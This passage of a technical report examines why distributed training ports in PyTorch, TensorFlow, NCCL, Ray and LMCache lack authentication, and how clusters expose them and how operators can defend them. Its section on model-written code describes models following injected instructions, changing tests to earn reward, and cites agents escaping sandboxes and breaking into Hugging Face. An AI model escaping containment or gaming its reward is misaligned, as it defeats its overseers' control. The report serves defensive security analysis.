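| Gloo | Redirect connections through the store, then read and alter gradients | No | No, but some builds can | Nothing of its own; PyTorch's policy applies within PyTorch |
| TensorFlow's server | Run graphs that read and write files, which amounts to running code | No | No | Nothing outside a trusted network |
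| MXNet's servers | Run code, copy the model, set its weights | No | No | Nothing outside a trusted network; the project has retired |

### The two policies side by side

PyTorch 2.6.0's *Security Policy* matches TensorFlow's almost sentence for sentence, so one team probably adapted the other's text. Both teams intend their software "for internal communication only" and give performance as the reason for having no authorization protocol. Both warn that anyone with access to the network can run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user who started the program.

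TensorFlow's warning covers a single program, `tf.train.Server`. PyTorch's covers all of the framework's distributed features, including RPC, TCPStore and c10d, the collective operations layer. The wider wording is less accurate, because TCPStore doesn't run anything it receives and an all-reduce only does arithmetic. Overstating the danger does little harm, but an engineer reading PyTorch's warning couldn't tell that an RPC port needs protection more urgently than TCPStore does.

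The policies also define what counts as a vulnerability. PyTorch's developers do not count anything covered in their policy's section on distributed features. TensorFlow's developers ask anyone reporting a flaw to describe an attack that violates their policy's assumptions.

TensorFlow's policy goes further than PyTorch's on systems shared by several tenants (separate customers or teams). TensorFlow's developers recommend isolating tenants' models from each other on the network, partly so that a malicious tenant can't send graphs that run under another's identity. They therefore expect some users to have untrusted people on their network. But they leave the isolation to those users and don't treat problems caused by a lack of it as vulnerabilities in TensorFlow.

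Other projects rely on PyTorch's security policy. *Add information on security expectations with this software* (Adams, 2025) changed the security policy of DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models, by adding a sentence that refers users to PyTorch's policy. The sentence describes that policy as advice on interacting securely with models and doesn't mention networks. A DeepSpeed user who trains only their own model could reasonably skip the link and miss the warning about open ports.

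### When PyTorch's warning appeared

PyTorch's entire security policy in version 1.13.1, from late 2022, was *Reporting Security Issues*, which is seven lines long and explains only how to report a flaw. The RPC framework was about three years old by then. A June 2024 change to the policy, *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, shows that the warning about distributed features was already there.

According to Arghire, the researcher who found CVE-2024-5480 reported it on 12 April 2024, between those dates. Neither copy of the policy shows whether the warning existed by then. If it did, the researcher reported something that PyTorch's developers had already disclaimed. If it didn't, the developers may have written the warning in response, and "documented behaviour" would be a weaker defence against the report, though still a fair description of the software from then on.

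By the autumn, the warning had become useful in disputes. On 1 October 2024, Bonaccorso (2024), in *Bug#1072969*, closed Debian's bug about CVE-2024-5480 as a non-issue, linked to the policy's section on distributed features, and hoped that the CVE record would be rejected. Huntr rejected the record the next day, though this may be a coincidence.

### Reasons to leave the checks out

PyTorch RPC exists to run functions that other processes choose. Developers can normally fix a vulnerability without removing the feature that contains it, but an update that stopped RPC from running those functions would defeat its purpose. The same applies to TensorFlow's server, which exists to run the graphs it receives.

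There is also a case for putting the protection in the network. A training job may use TCPStore, NCCL and Gloo together, each with its own ports. If each library were responsible for its own check, an attacker would need to find only one that was missing or badly written. The cluster's owner can put a single firewall in front of all of them, including ports that the engineer running the job doesn't know about.

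Gradient traffic best illustrates the argument about speed. At four bytes per value, a model with a billion parameters has a 4 GB gradient array. In a ring of eight ranks, each rank sends 14 segments of 0.5 GB at every step, or 7 GB. Over 10,000 steps, each rank sends 70 TB, all of which would have to be encrypted.

Clear limits also save maintainers' time, which has become scarcer now that AI models can search code for flaws cheaply. In *Keeping up with AI*, Olson, Murphy and Patro (2026) describe this pressure on their own project, the open-source database Valkey. Valkey published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026. In one two-week period, three researchers independently reported the same bug in a rarely used feature. The project responded in part by reconsidering what counts as a vulnerability, since a malicious user who can already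 run commands can usually delete or change data without a bug.

### Where the reasons fall short

RPC is meant to run functions for the other processes in a job, which doesn't justify running them for processes outside it. SSH also runs commands that arrive from another machine, but it checks who is sending them first. PyTorch's developers could add such a check without taking anything away from honest users, so the lack of a check is a separate issue from remote execution itself.

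The comparison with Valkey has the same gap. Valkey used to issue CVE records for minor issues such as a crash caused by an authenticated client. Someone who connects to a PyTorch RPC port gets at least as much power as that client without authenticating.

Speed is a good reason not to encrypt every gradient, but a poor reason to skip authenticating peers when they connect. If each check took 10 milliseconds, a high estimate, and eight ranks made their 28 connections one at a time, the job would start 0.28 seconds later. The delay would recur only if the ranks had to reconnect.

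The check would add little time even to a very large job, because computing a keyed checksum over a short message takes microseconds. With 98,304 ranks connecting to one store, as in the TCPStore test described earlier, checks of 10 microseconds each would add about one second in total if the server ran them one after another. The delay would matter only if the check were much slower. At 10 milliseconds each, the checks would add about 16 minutes.

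A key check at connection time would stop the attacker assumed here, who can only open connections, unless that attacker obtained the key. It wouldn't help against someone who can alter traffic between two ranks.

Even a slow check would not affect the speed of jobs run by teams that left it off. NCCL's optional encryption works this way, although speed matters at least as much there as in RPC. A better objection, found in neither policy, is that somebody has to distribute the keys. Every process would need a key before it started, and a missing or outdated one could stop an expensive job.

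The "trusted network only" position depends on operators being able to keep a port on a network they trust. PyTorch does not make this easy, because TCPStore listens on every interface by default. A warning to use only a trusted network is much less useful to operators whose software also listens on networks they did not choose.

vLLM's developers have treated this as a security problem more than once. Besides the PyNcclPipe flaw, they published an advisory about the software's connection to Mooncake, another system for moving a model's cache between machines. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* reproduces it. The advisory accepts that the port has to be on the network by design. One of its complaints is that the sockets listened on all interfaces, so that an operator could not confine them to a private, trusted network.

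PyTorch's developers chose a safer default for TorchServe, a program for running trained models. According to its *Security Policy*, TorchServe's ports accept connections only from the same machine unless the operator changes the address, and the developers warn about opening them to every interface. A training job on several machines can't use that default because its processes have to reach each other. The nearest equivalent would be to listen only on the address the engineer supplied, with an explicit option for jobs in containers or behind address translation.

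The trusted-network position is a good reason not to treat remote function calls as a bug, but it is a much weaker defence of software that provides no way to authenticate peers and listens on more network interfaces than the user specified.

### LMCache gets a CVE and a fix

LMCache is open-source software that stores and reuses the intermediate results of language models so that servers such as vLLM can answer faster. In one mode, the cache runs as a separate server that doesn't authenticate the model processes connecting to it through ZeroMQ, the messaging library that MXNet also used.

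On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in that server. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that one type of message contained a pickle. The server loaded the pickle while reading the message's arguments, before checking the message's type. A single message from an unauthenticated sender could therefore run code, which would run as root on the project's official container images.

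By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine. JFrog's severity score of 9.8 applies when an operator has given the server an address that other machines can reach, as operators do to share a cache between machines. LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on clusters, configured the server to listen on every network interface, so an operator who starts from that example loses the protection of the default.

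No fix existed on the day of the disclosure, so JFrog advised restricting the port to the local machine or a trusted cluster network in the meantime. PyTorch's developers give their users similar advice. JFrog added that a firewall reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because any machine that can still connect can run code.

A fixed version, 0.5.6, was available by 16 October. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a threat database, the new version replaces pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format, and accepts only permitted types. The example deployments now listen only on the local machine, and the containers no longer run as root. OffSeq classes the flaw as missing authentication but does not list authentication among the changes. If the developers added none, anyone who can reach the port may still be able to use the cache, though not to run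 code through pickle.

### What separates LMCache from PyTorch

The two ports differ mainly in purpose. LMCache's server stores and returns data, which it could still do if its developers removed pickle. PyTorch RPC is meant to run functions for remote callers, so it would still run an unauthenticated caller's functions if its messages were encoded in MessagePack.

One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the developers could stop strangers from running code just by changing how the software reads messages. That was possible in LMCache and probably in vLLM's PyNcclPipe, but not in PyTorch RPC or TensorFlow's server. This test matches what happened to the records fairly well. It also suggests that MXNet's pickled optimizer, which most jobs didn't need, was a flaw even though its developers had documented the danger.

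However, the test covers only changes to the message format, and PyTorch's developers could also block unauthorised clients by authenticating connections. The test helps explain why LMCache was fixed quickly, but it doesn't show that PyTorch RPC needs no fix.

LMCache has the standing CVE record, although its default setting was safer than PyTorch's. LMCache's server was closed to other machines until an operator opened it, while PyTorch's distributed features accept connections from anywhere.

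A flaw can be treated as a vulnerability even when the software runs on an internal network. AITER is an AMD library for running models on AMD's GPUs, and some of its processes unpickle messages that arrive through a queue. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8, although one route to it requires an attacker who can already reach the queue on the cluster network. That attacker is in much the same position as the stranger in PyTorch's case. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, also treats unauthenticated unpickling in SGLang, a program for running language models, as a vulnerability, and recommends that project maintainers avoid pickle.

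The issuer of a CVE record has to judge what a product is supposed to do, and the only description of that is usually the one the product's developers wrote.

### What a rejected record does for defenders

Rejecting a record should spare people pointless warnings like the one the forum user got from Black Duck. Across everyone who installs PyTorch but never starts RPC, such warnings waste a lot of time and lead people to ignore the scanner.

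However, security scanners can still flag a vulnerability after its CVE record is rejected. The warning in *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan* came from Black Duck's own entry, BDSA-2024-3458, which remained active after Huntr rejected the CVE record. *CVE-2024-5480*, from the scanner vendor Checkmarx, still gave the rejected record a severity score of 10 out of 10 in April 2026.

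Where the rejection does take effect, it removes the warning for everyone, including teams with an exposed RPC port. Because these scanners check only the installed version, they can warn all users of that version or none.

A record that wrongly lists a fix can be worse. OSV lists the disputed CVE-2024-48063 as fixed in PyTorch 2.5.0. Suppose one engineer has version 2.4.1 on a laptop and never uses RPC, while a team runs RPC with version 2.6.0 on a shared cluster. A scanner using OSV's entry would warn the engineer but not the team, although only the team is at risk.

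OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), published more than a year after the original CVE record, still lists the vLLM flaw with a severity score of 9.8. A scanner can therefore alert people with an affected version of vLLM, but not users of another program that relies on the same TCPStore default, because PyTorch itself has no record for it.

Debian's entry for CVE-2024-48063, which lists the problem as unfixed but "unimportant", comes closer to what a defender needs. A reader who follows its link to PyTorch's policy can work out that upgrading won't help and that the risk depends on the network. But many organizations sort warnings by severity, and one marked "unimportant" may never reach the person who knows whether the port is open.

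## How training ports become reachable on shared clusters

A training port relies on the network to keep others out, but on a shared cluster, other people's programs usually run on the same network. Kubernetes, which runs containers on clusters, lets programs connect to each other unless someone sets rules to block them, and clusters built for scientific computing have traditionally been just as open internally. Attackers have broken into thousands of servers running Ray, a system for running Python across many machines, through a port with much the same weakness as PyTorch RPC's. There seem to be no publicly known attacks through PyTorch's distributed features, TensorFlow's servers or NCCL.

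### Kubernetes allows every connection by default

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, groups of one or more containers. The owner of a cluster often gives each team a namespace, a named section of the cluster for its pods. Namespaces do not block network traffic between teams. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, which covers version 1.36, a pod accepts all incoming connections until a network policy applies to it. Without such a policy, one team's notebook can connect to another team's training job.

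A network policy lists the connections that certain pods may make or receive, but it has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces it, and some plugins don't support policies. Policies also only add permissions, so if an engineer adds one that admits all traffic, perhaps to get a stuck job running, no other policy can block that traffic.

A small mistake in a policy can also admit unintended traffic. In one of Kubernetes' examples, a rule admits only pods labelled "client" in namespaces labelled "alice". With one extra hyphen, it admits every pod in those namespaces, as well as any "client" pod in the policy's own namespace. Kubernetes also has no built-in way to set a default policy for all namespaces, so a new team's namespace is open until someone adds a policy.

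### Containers on the host's network

A pod can use the network address of the machine it runs on instead of having its own. Engineers sometimes set up training pods this way so that NCCL can use the machine's fast network cards directly.

Kubernetes does not define how policies treat such pods. Most network plugins can't distinguish these pods' traffic from the machine's own, so they ignore the pods when applying rules that select by label. A team could write a correct policy for its training pods, see it listed as active, and still have open ports.

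The same setting can also expose a training pod to other pods on its machine, because a network policy cannot block connections from the machine on which a pod runs. If a notebook uses the host's network and Kubernetes places it on the same machine as a training pod, the notebook's connections count as the machine's own, and the training pod's policy lets them through.

### Slurm and the open internal network

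Many universities and laboratories run training jobs under the Slurm job scheduler, which requires network connectivity in both directions between all the machines in a cluster. Slurm's own programs need only certain ports, and the *Network Configuration Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, lists them for sites that want to open no others.

Training jobs make it hard to keep to such a short list of open ports. *Open Network Ports*, from the cluster vendor Penguin Solutions, explains that communication libraries may need further ports, which depend on the application. It adds that allowing all traffic on the internal network is often convenient, and gives an example rule that does so for a block of 256 addresses. This is tempting with NCCL because it listens on any free port, so an administrator can't know in advance which one to open.

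Large scientific clusters, known as high-performance computing (HPC) systems, also traditionally have open internal networks. *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (2017) describes HPC users as having unrestricted use of the internal network, which leaves each application to provide its own authentication. If the developer has not written any, as with PyTorch RPC, the application is unprotected.

MIT's SuperCloud cluster has an unusual firewall that checks users instead of port numbers. When one process tries to connect to another, the receiving machine asks the sending machine which user owns the process. According to *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016), the connection goes through only in these cases:

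- Both processes belong to the same user.
- The connecting user belongs to the main group of the listening process. Collaborators can use this to share a service on purpose.
- The administrators have exempted one of the users, as they do for system services.

This firewall suits training jobs well because a job can open any number of random ports without exposing them to other users. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) describes port-based rules as impractical on HPC systems and presents this firewall as the alternative. The firewall covers TCP and UDP, so it would block another user from connecting during NCCL's TCP setup but would not inspect RDMA traffic. It also can't protect against malicious code already running under the victim's account.

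### A rule opened to make the job start

Cloud machines usually sit behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections until the customer adds a rule. This protects a training job while it runs on one machine, but when the job needs a second machine, the customer has to add a rule so the two can connect.

Suppose an engineer starts the two-machine PyTorch job described earlier and it hangs because the launchers can't reach each other. A blocked port looks just like a slow machine, so the cause isn't obvious. The engineer opens port 29400, and the machines complete the rendezvous. Then the job hangs again, because NCCL has chosen another port that is still blocked. After this happens a few times, it is natural to open every port.

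That rule may be harmless if it admits only the two machines' private addresses. If it admits any address, the job works just as well, but a machine with a public address exposes all its training ports to the internet. The engineer sees no error that would prompt them to narrow the rule, and it will also apply to the next job on those machines. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

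### A foothold on a neighbouring machine

A firewall around the cluster does not protect against an attacker who already controls a machine inside it. That machine might be an old web server or another customer's rented GPU, and need not be used for training.

The best recent evidence on rented clusters comes from Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. Between April and July 2026, they and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. One provider had put several customers on shared machines in a single Kubernetes cluster. It did not properly enforce a policy of refusing connections by default, and much of its software was more than two years out of date. The testers used these weaknesses to run code in another customer's part of the cluster. (They owned both accounts.)

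They also found gaps in the InfiniBand partitions meant to separate customers. One provider had set up a separate partition for them but left the default one active, and they could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, some belonging to other customers. On another cluster, their four machines could find 80 machines on the network but could not reach each other. Seeing a machine's name does not by itself give access to its gradients, but a badly configured partition could also allow the forged RDMA writes described earlier.

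Nanos and colleagues did not report testing any training port or say how many of the 32 clusters had each problem. They note that the leading AI labs generally rent whole machines and insist on strict controls. The largest training jobs are therefore probably less exposed to other customers than those of a start-up or university, though a lab's own staff and programs still share its network.

### Two research groups and one notebook

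To see how these openings combine, suppose a university's Kubernetes cluster has no network policies. An imaging group is using PyTorch RPC to train a model on hospital scans. A language group has a notebook, a web page for running Python, on the same cluster. The groups have separate namespaces and can't access each other's files.

A student in the language group installs a Python package that an attacker has tampered with. The attacker's code now runs inside the notebook, finds the imaging group's job and ends up with a copy of its model. Each step depends on a missing control:

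| What happens | Missing control | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The student installs the package | A list of approved packages | The attacker would not have got into the notebook this way |
| The attacker finds the job's address on a monitoring page shared by both groups | Separate monitoring for each group | The attacker would have needed another way to find the job |
| The notebook connects to the RPC port | A network policy for either group | The connection would have failed |
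| The training process accepts the notebook as a peer | Authentication | The process would have closed the connection before unpickling anything |
| The process runs the function that the attacker names | A short list of permitted functions, applied during unpickling | The attacker could have called only functions on the list |
| The function reads the storage key and copies the model to an outside server | A key limited to the files this job needs, and limits on outgoing connections | The copy might have failed, but the attacker could still have tampered with the training |

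The network policy is the earliest reliable barrier either group could have set up on its own. Kubernetes allows a connection between two pods only if the sender's and receiver's policies both permit it, so the language group could have protected the imaging group by restricting outbound connections from its own notebook. The imaging group could not have switched on authentication instead, because PyTorch RPC has none.

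The attacker's access depends on the job and the cluster. If the imaging group's pods had used the host's network, most network plugins would have ignored a policy that selected those pods by label, and the notebook's own policy would have mattered more. If the job had used only all-reduce, the attacker would have found TCPStore instead of an RPC port, and could have disrupted the job but not immediately run code in it. On a Slurm cluster with MIT's firewall, the connection would have failed because the two processes belonged to different users.

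### Code that a model wrote

The attacker's package in this example could also be a program written by a language model. vLLM's developers warn about this risk in a demonstration tool, off by default, that lets a model write Python and run it in a container. When an operator turns the tool on, the container uses the machine's ordinary Docker network settings, which may let it reach the machine and the local network. The developers say the code could attack `torch.distributed` ports (those of PyTorch's distributed features) if it can reach them. The code might also reach the address from which a cloud machine fetches its credentials.

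Even a model with no harmful aim of its own might follow instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or document it reads. By default, this container does little to limit the code's network connections, though an operator may reasonably think of it as a sandbox because it limits which files the code can touch. vLLM's developers suggest that operators build a more strictly isolated version for real use.

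Reinforcement learning could create the same problem on a larger scale. When a model learns to program this way, the training system runs the programs it writes and rewards those that pass its tests. If a job runs 1,000 programs at each of 1,000 steps, a behavior that appears in one in a million programs will occur once on average. Training may also encourage interference, since a program that changes the tests or the scores would earn the reward.

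Whether those programs can reach the training ports depends on where they run. The vLLM warning applies to them if they run in a container on the training machines with ordinary Docker settings, but not if they run on separate machines that can't open connections to the training network. The warning covers only vLLM's demonstration tool, and there seems to be little public documentation of how AI companies separate the two networks. There is better evidence that models in training will attack what they can reach. Nanos and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes in 2026 through a package server and later broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but they don't mention an attack on a training port.

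### What internet scans have counted

No public internet scan seems to have counted open ports belonging to PyTorch's distributed features, TensorFlow's servers, NCCL or Gloo. The available figures cover other AI software.

The most thorough counts come from Censys, a company that scans the whole public IPv4 internet. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% from October 2025. More than two fifths of them ran n8n, a tool for automating office work. The earlier *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (Censys, 2026) gives a somewhat higher total of 294,000 addresses for 43 products. The products it names, such as Ollama and LiteLLM, run trained models or connect them to other software. Censys cautions that an exposed server is not necessarily vulnerable.

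The security company Intruder instead used public logs of TLS certificates to find about 2 million machines with 1 million exposed services (The Hacker News, 2026). This method probably misses most training machines, because TCPStore and NCCL do not use TLS by default and so need no certificate.

404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that a security researcher found thousands of machine-learning tools open to the internet, exposing information that could include training data and the settings used to build a model. This shows that teams leave parts of their training systems open by mistake, but not how many leave open a port that lets others run code.

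A scan for training ports would be hard to do well. Many of the ports have no fixed number. They also close when the job ends, so a scan would miss any job not running at the time. It would miss every port on a private network too, including the one in the two-group example. A team on a shared cluster would therefore learn little about its own risk from a scan that found almost nothing.

### Attacks on Ray

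Ray provides the best evidence of what happens when such a port is exposed to the internet. Engineers use it to spread Python programs, including training jobs, over a cluster. By default, anyone who can connect to its web interface can submit a job without authenticating. CVE-2023-48022 covers this behavior. Ray's developers dispute the record because they intend Ray only for a strictly controlled network, and there is no fixed version to upgrade to.

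Attackers were already using this interface in late 2023. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a second campaign, which they discovered in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers mainly used the compromised machines to mine cryptocurrency, but they also took database passwords and, on one server, had access to a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines.

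Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers on the internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand when they first investigated. These figures are rough, since elsewhere they report over 200,000 servers and a tenfold increase, which would mean a starting point of about 20,000. Some of the servers are also honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, but they saw the break-ins directly, and that evidence doesn't depend on the exact count.

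A newer flaw, CVE-2025-62593, affected even people who had not put Ray on the internet. According to CIRCL's copy of the record, *FKIE_CVE-2025-62593* (2025), an attacker could run code on a developer's machine if the developer visited a malicious website or was served a malicious advertisement in Firefox or Safari. The browser passed the attacker's request to Ray from the same machine, so restricting Ray to local connections would not have helped. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), attackers could also use the flaw against Ray on neighbouring machines.

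On 17 August 2026, CISA added this flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that US federal agencies had until 20 August to install the fix or stop using the software. Ray 2.52.0, which contains the fix, had been available for months. Ray's developers had not treated the open job interface as a bug, but they fixed this flaw, probably for the same reason that vLLM's developers fixed their TCPStore flaw: a user could follow the advice to keep the port private and still be attacked.

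### How far the comparison goes

Ray's job interface is most like PyTorch RPC and TensorFlow's server, whose developers also rely on users to run them on a trusted network. The attacks on Ray show that many users do not, even when the developers have told them to.

Ray is an easier target than PyTorch RPC because its job interface accepts ordinary web requests at a well-known port and can stay open for months. PyTorch RPC has its own message format, and its port closes when the job ends. An attacker could use PyTorch's public code to send messages in that format, but would have less time to find the port. The browser attack on Ray probably wouldn't work against TCPStore, because a web request does not begin with the fixed number that TCPStore expects. NCCL is even less like Ray, since it does not run functions for its peers.

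These differences may explain why there are no publicly known attacks on real training jobs through `torch.distributed`, TensorFlow's servers or NCCL. Researchers have shown that some such attacks are possible, for example in the reports on PyTorch RPC.

Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. Lumelsky and Elbaz could follow the attackers partly because Ray's dashboard keeps a history of submitted jobs and their output. TCPStore does not record which client set a key, and Kubernetes' network policies cannot log the connections they allow or block. A miner that takes over a cluster's processors will eventually slow down someone's work, but an intruder who copies a model through one of these ports and disconnects may cause no symptoms.

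## Proposed fixes and what each would stop

An operator can block untrusted machines from reaching a training port, require peers to authenticate, encrypt the connection, or limit what a connected peer can make the receiver do. Most teams can already restrict access to the port with little effort. Support for authentication and encryption depends on the library. NCCL and Gloo offer both as options, but PyTorch RPC and TCPStore have no setting for a key or a certificate. Once an attacker controls one of the job's own processes, only the limits on connected peers still work.

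### Closing the port to outsiders

The simplest fix is to listen only on a private address, as vLLM has done for its cache transfers since version 0.8.5. NCCL has a setting for this, `NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME`. According to NVIDIA, NCCL treats the value as a prefix, so `eth` selects both `eth0` and `eth1`. If `eth1` is the public interface, NCCL may use it. Writing `=eth0` selects only that interface. An administrator can apply the setting to the whole machine in `/etc/nccl.conf`, so users don't have to remember it.

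Restricting NCCL to a private link can still leave the TCPStore exposed. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (Iyer, 2026) describes a small university cluster of two desktop machines that trained a language model with 896.5 million parameters over about four days. A fibre cable connected the machines directly, and Iyer set NCCL to use only that cable, so an outsider would have had to tap it or break into one of the machines to read the gradients. However, the job also needed a TCPStore, for which Iyer chose port 29501, and the containers used the machines' own network addresses. Administrators and students reached the machines over Tailscale, a virtual private network (VPN). With PyTorch's default, the TCPStore port would also have accepted connections from the VPN unless a firewall or Tailscale's access rules blocked them.

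A firewall can block outside connections to these ports, whichever library opened them. It is fairly easy to set up for vLLM, whose internal ports have fixed defaults, such as 14579 for cache transfers. NCCL picks any free port, so for a training job it is more practical to list the job's machines in the rule. Those machines may connect to each other on any port, and nothing else may connect to them. Someone then has to update the list whenever a failed machine is replaced.

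On Kubernetes, the program that launches a job can automatically block connections from pods outside the job. It gives all the job's pods a label unique to that job, creates a network policy that lets them accept traffic only from pods with that label, and deletes the policy when the job ends. This adds almost no overhead and needs no change to the training code. It doesn't work for pods on the host's network if the network plugin ignores policies for them. It also doesn't protect against colleagues who can create pods in the same namespace, because they can give their own pods the same label.

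RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system's firewall, so it needs separate partitions on the network itself. Only the cluster's administrators can set these up, and they need to test them from inside, because leaving the default partition active can defeat the separation. One provider that SemiAnalysis tested had left it active.

All of these fixes keep the attacker outside a boundary. If the boundary holds, it stops attackers on the internet, and if it surrounds a single job, it also stops other tenants. Anyone who gets inside can still reach the same open ports.

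### A key for each job

A port can also check who is connecting. The cheapest way is to give every process in the job the same random key, *K*, and have each side show that it knows *K* without sending it. One way to do this uses HMAC, the keyed checksum described earlier:

1. Rank 1 connects to rank 0 and sends a random number, *a*.
2. Rank 0 picks a random number of its own, *b*. It sends *b* and the checksum HMAC(*K*, "rank 0", *a*, *b*).
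3. Rank 1 computes the same checksum. If the two match, the other side knows *K*, and rank 1 replies with HMAC(*K*, "rank 1", *a*, *b*).
4. Rank 0 checks the reply and closes the connection if it is wrong. Until then, it reads nothing else from the connection and unpickles nothing.

The random numbers are new each time, so an attacker who records one exchange can't replay it. The words "rank 0" and "rank 1" prevent an attacker from sending rank 0's own checksum back to it. The key has to be long and random, because an attacker who receives the checksum in step 2 can test guesses against it for as long as they like.

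Python's standard library already includes a similar check, which processes can run on a connection before exchanging pickles. NCCL's magic value is a much weaker check because the ranks send it unencrypted.

Horovod, the all-reduce system mentioned earlier, already creates a random key for each job. Its launcher's services use the key to attach an HMAC to the messages they exchange, and they check the HMAC before unpickling a message. But the key-value server behind CVE-2026-31234 doesn't check for the key, so it still accepts values from anyone.

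vLLM has a similar gap in the web server that takes users' requests. An operator can set an API key, but according to vLLM's developers it covers only addresses that begin with `/v1`. Without the key, a stranger who can reach the server can still run the model through `/invocations` or pause it through `/pause`. If the operator has turned on development mode, another unprotected address runs any RPC method on vLLM's engine.

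Ray added token authentication in version 2.52.0, initially switched off by default. A client sends the token with its requests, and Ray rejects requests without it. Token authentication would have stopped most of the attacks on Ray described earlier. A token is simpler than a challenge and reply, but anyone who captures it in unencrypted traffic can reuse it.

A job key adds very little overhead at run time, as the earlier estimate of connection times showed. Giving the key to every process is harder. In a PyTorch job, TCPStore is not a safe place for the key, even though the ranks already use it to share other data, because anyone who can reach the store could read it. The launcher has to deliver the key another way, such as through a Kubernetes secret or a file that only the job's owner can read. Passing it on the command line is risky on a shared machine, because other users can often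 see running commands.

A job key doesn't stop an attacker who can alter traffic. It also doesn't stop a compromised rank, because that rank has the key and can pose as any other rank.

### A certificate for each rank

Mutual TLS fixes some of these problems by giving each rank its own private key and a certificate of its identity, signed by an authority the other ranks trust. Rank 5 can then prove that it is rank 5 but can't pose as rank 1. Unlike the job key, TLS also protects everything sent after authentication.

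Certificates take more work to run than a shared key. Somebody has to operate the certificate authority, issue a certificate to every process and replace certificates before they expire. If a certificate expired during a long job, it might cause no trouble until torchrun restarted the workers, and then stop them from reconnecting. The program must also check that a certificate belongs to this job. If a company's authority certifies every server in the building and the program accepts any certificate it has signed, an attacker who has broken into an old web server could use that server's certificate to connect.

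PyTorch RPC and TCPStore have no built-in TLS, but an operator can put a small proxy beside each process to wrap its TCP connections in mutual TLS. On Kubernetes, a service mesh such as Istio does this without changes to the training program. The proxy protects the process only if the original port is closed to everything else. This approach usually doesn't cover pods on the host's network or RDMA traffic, so it suits a large job's control traffic better than its gradients.

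### TLS in NCCL and Gloo

NCCL can now encrypt its TCP connections itself. The feature probably arrived in version 2.32, since NVIDIA's documentation for that version includes it and the release notes for 2.31.2 do not.

To use NCCL's encryption, an engineer needs a copy of NCCL built with OpenSSL 3, a widely used encryption library that the ordinary build leaves out. Every process then calls `ncclSetEncryption` with the same secret key of at least 32 bytes before NCCL creates its unique ID or opens any connection. NVIDIA states that NCCL uses this key to authenticate the TLS handshakes and to derive new encryption keys for each connection. Because every process has the same key, authentication shows only that a peer belongs to the job.

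This fix closes the main route into a collective operation. An attacker who copies the unique ID from TCPStore can still connect to rank 0 but can't complete the handshake. Replacing the ID with one that points to a hostile machine can still stop the job from starting, but the ranks won't exchange gradients with that machine.

If the engineer sets a key but NCCL lacks TLS support or can't load OpenSSL, it returns an error instead of running the job unencrypted. Without the error, the job would run normally and nobody would notice the missing encryption, much as with TCPStore's listening address.

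The protection covers only NCCL's own sockets, which carry the messages ranks use to find each other and any gradients sent over TCP. It does not cover InfiniBand and other RDMA connections, NVLink (NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs), shared memory, or plugins that bring their own transport. Shared-memory data stays inside one machine, so that gap matters little. The RDMA gap matters a lot because NCCL prefers RDMA wherever the hardware supports it. On a cluster with RDMA, NCCL would therefore block outsiders during setup but still send the gradients unencrypted.

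A team that needs encrypted gradients on such a cluster can set `NCCL_NET` to `Socket`, which makes NCCL use TCP between machines. The team then loses the speed of the InfiniBand network.

PyTorch, or the team's own code, has to call `ncclSetEncryption` before PyTorch starts NCCL, so installing a newer NCCL does not enable encryption by itself.

Gloo's TLS transport is older. In Debian's copy of the PyTorch 2.6 source, Linux builds that include it still use plain TCP unless the environment variable `GLOO_DEVICE_TRANSPORT` is set to `TCP_TLS`. Other variables give the locations of the private key, the certificate and the trusted certificate authorities. If the operator selects TLS in a build that lacks it, PyTorch stops with an error.

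Each process therefore has everything it needs for mutual TLS. PyTorch passes the TLS settings to Gloo without specifying whether the accepting side must require a certificate, so it is worth testing the port with a client that has no certificate. If the connecting side checks certificates, overwriting an address in TCPStore no longer redirects gradients to an outsider's machine, because that machine can't present a certificate the rank accepts.

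It is less clear whether two newer PyTorch projects, Monarch and torchcomms, authenticate peers by default. Monarch lets one controlling program start and direct processes across a cluster. If it accepted a stranger as the controller, the stranger would have about the same power as on an RPC port. torchcomms is a layer over NCCL and similar libraries, so encryption would depend on those libraries and on a way to give them a key. Operators should treat both projects as unauthenticated until a test shows otherwise.

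### Encrypting the whole network path

WireGuard and IPsec work below the level of any training library and encrypt traffic between machines, so they also protect TCPStore and PyTorch RPC. With WireGuard, which Tailscale is built on, each machine has a key pair and a list of the public keys it accepts, and it ignores packets from anyone else. IPsec does a similar job and is more often built into hardware.

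The operator must still make sure the training ports accept connections only through the encrypted path. Otherwise a stranger can connect to them directly, even though the job's own traffic is safe.

Both protocols authenticate machines rather than processes. If another user's notebook runs on one of the job's machines, its connections go through the same tunnel and look legitimate. This hardly matters on a cluster that gives each job whole machines, but where users share machines, a job key would block these connections, which WireGuard lets through.

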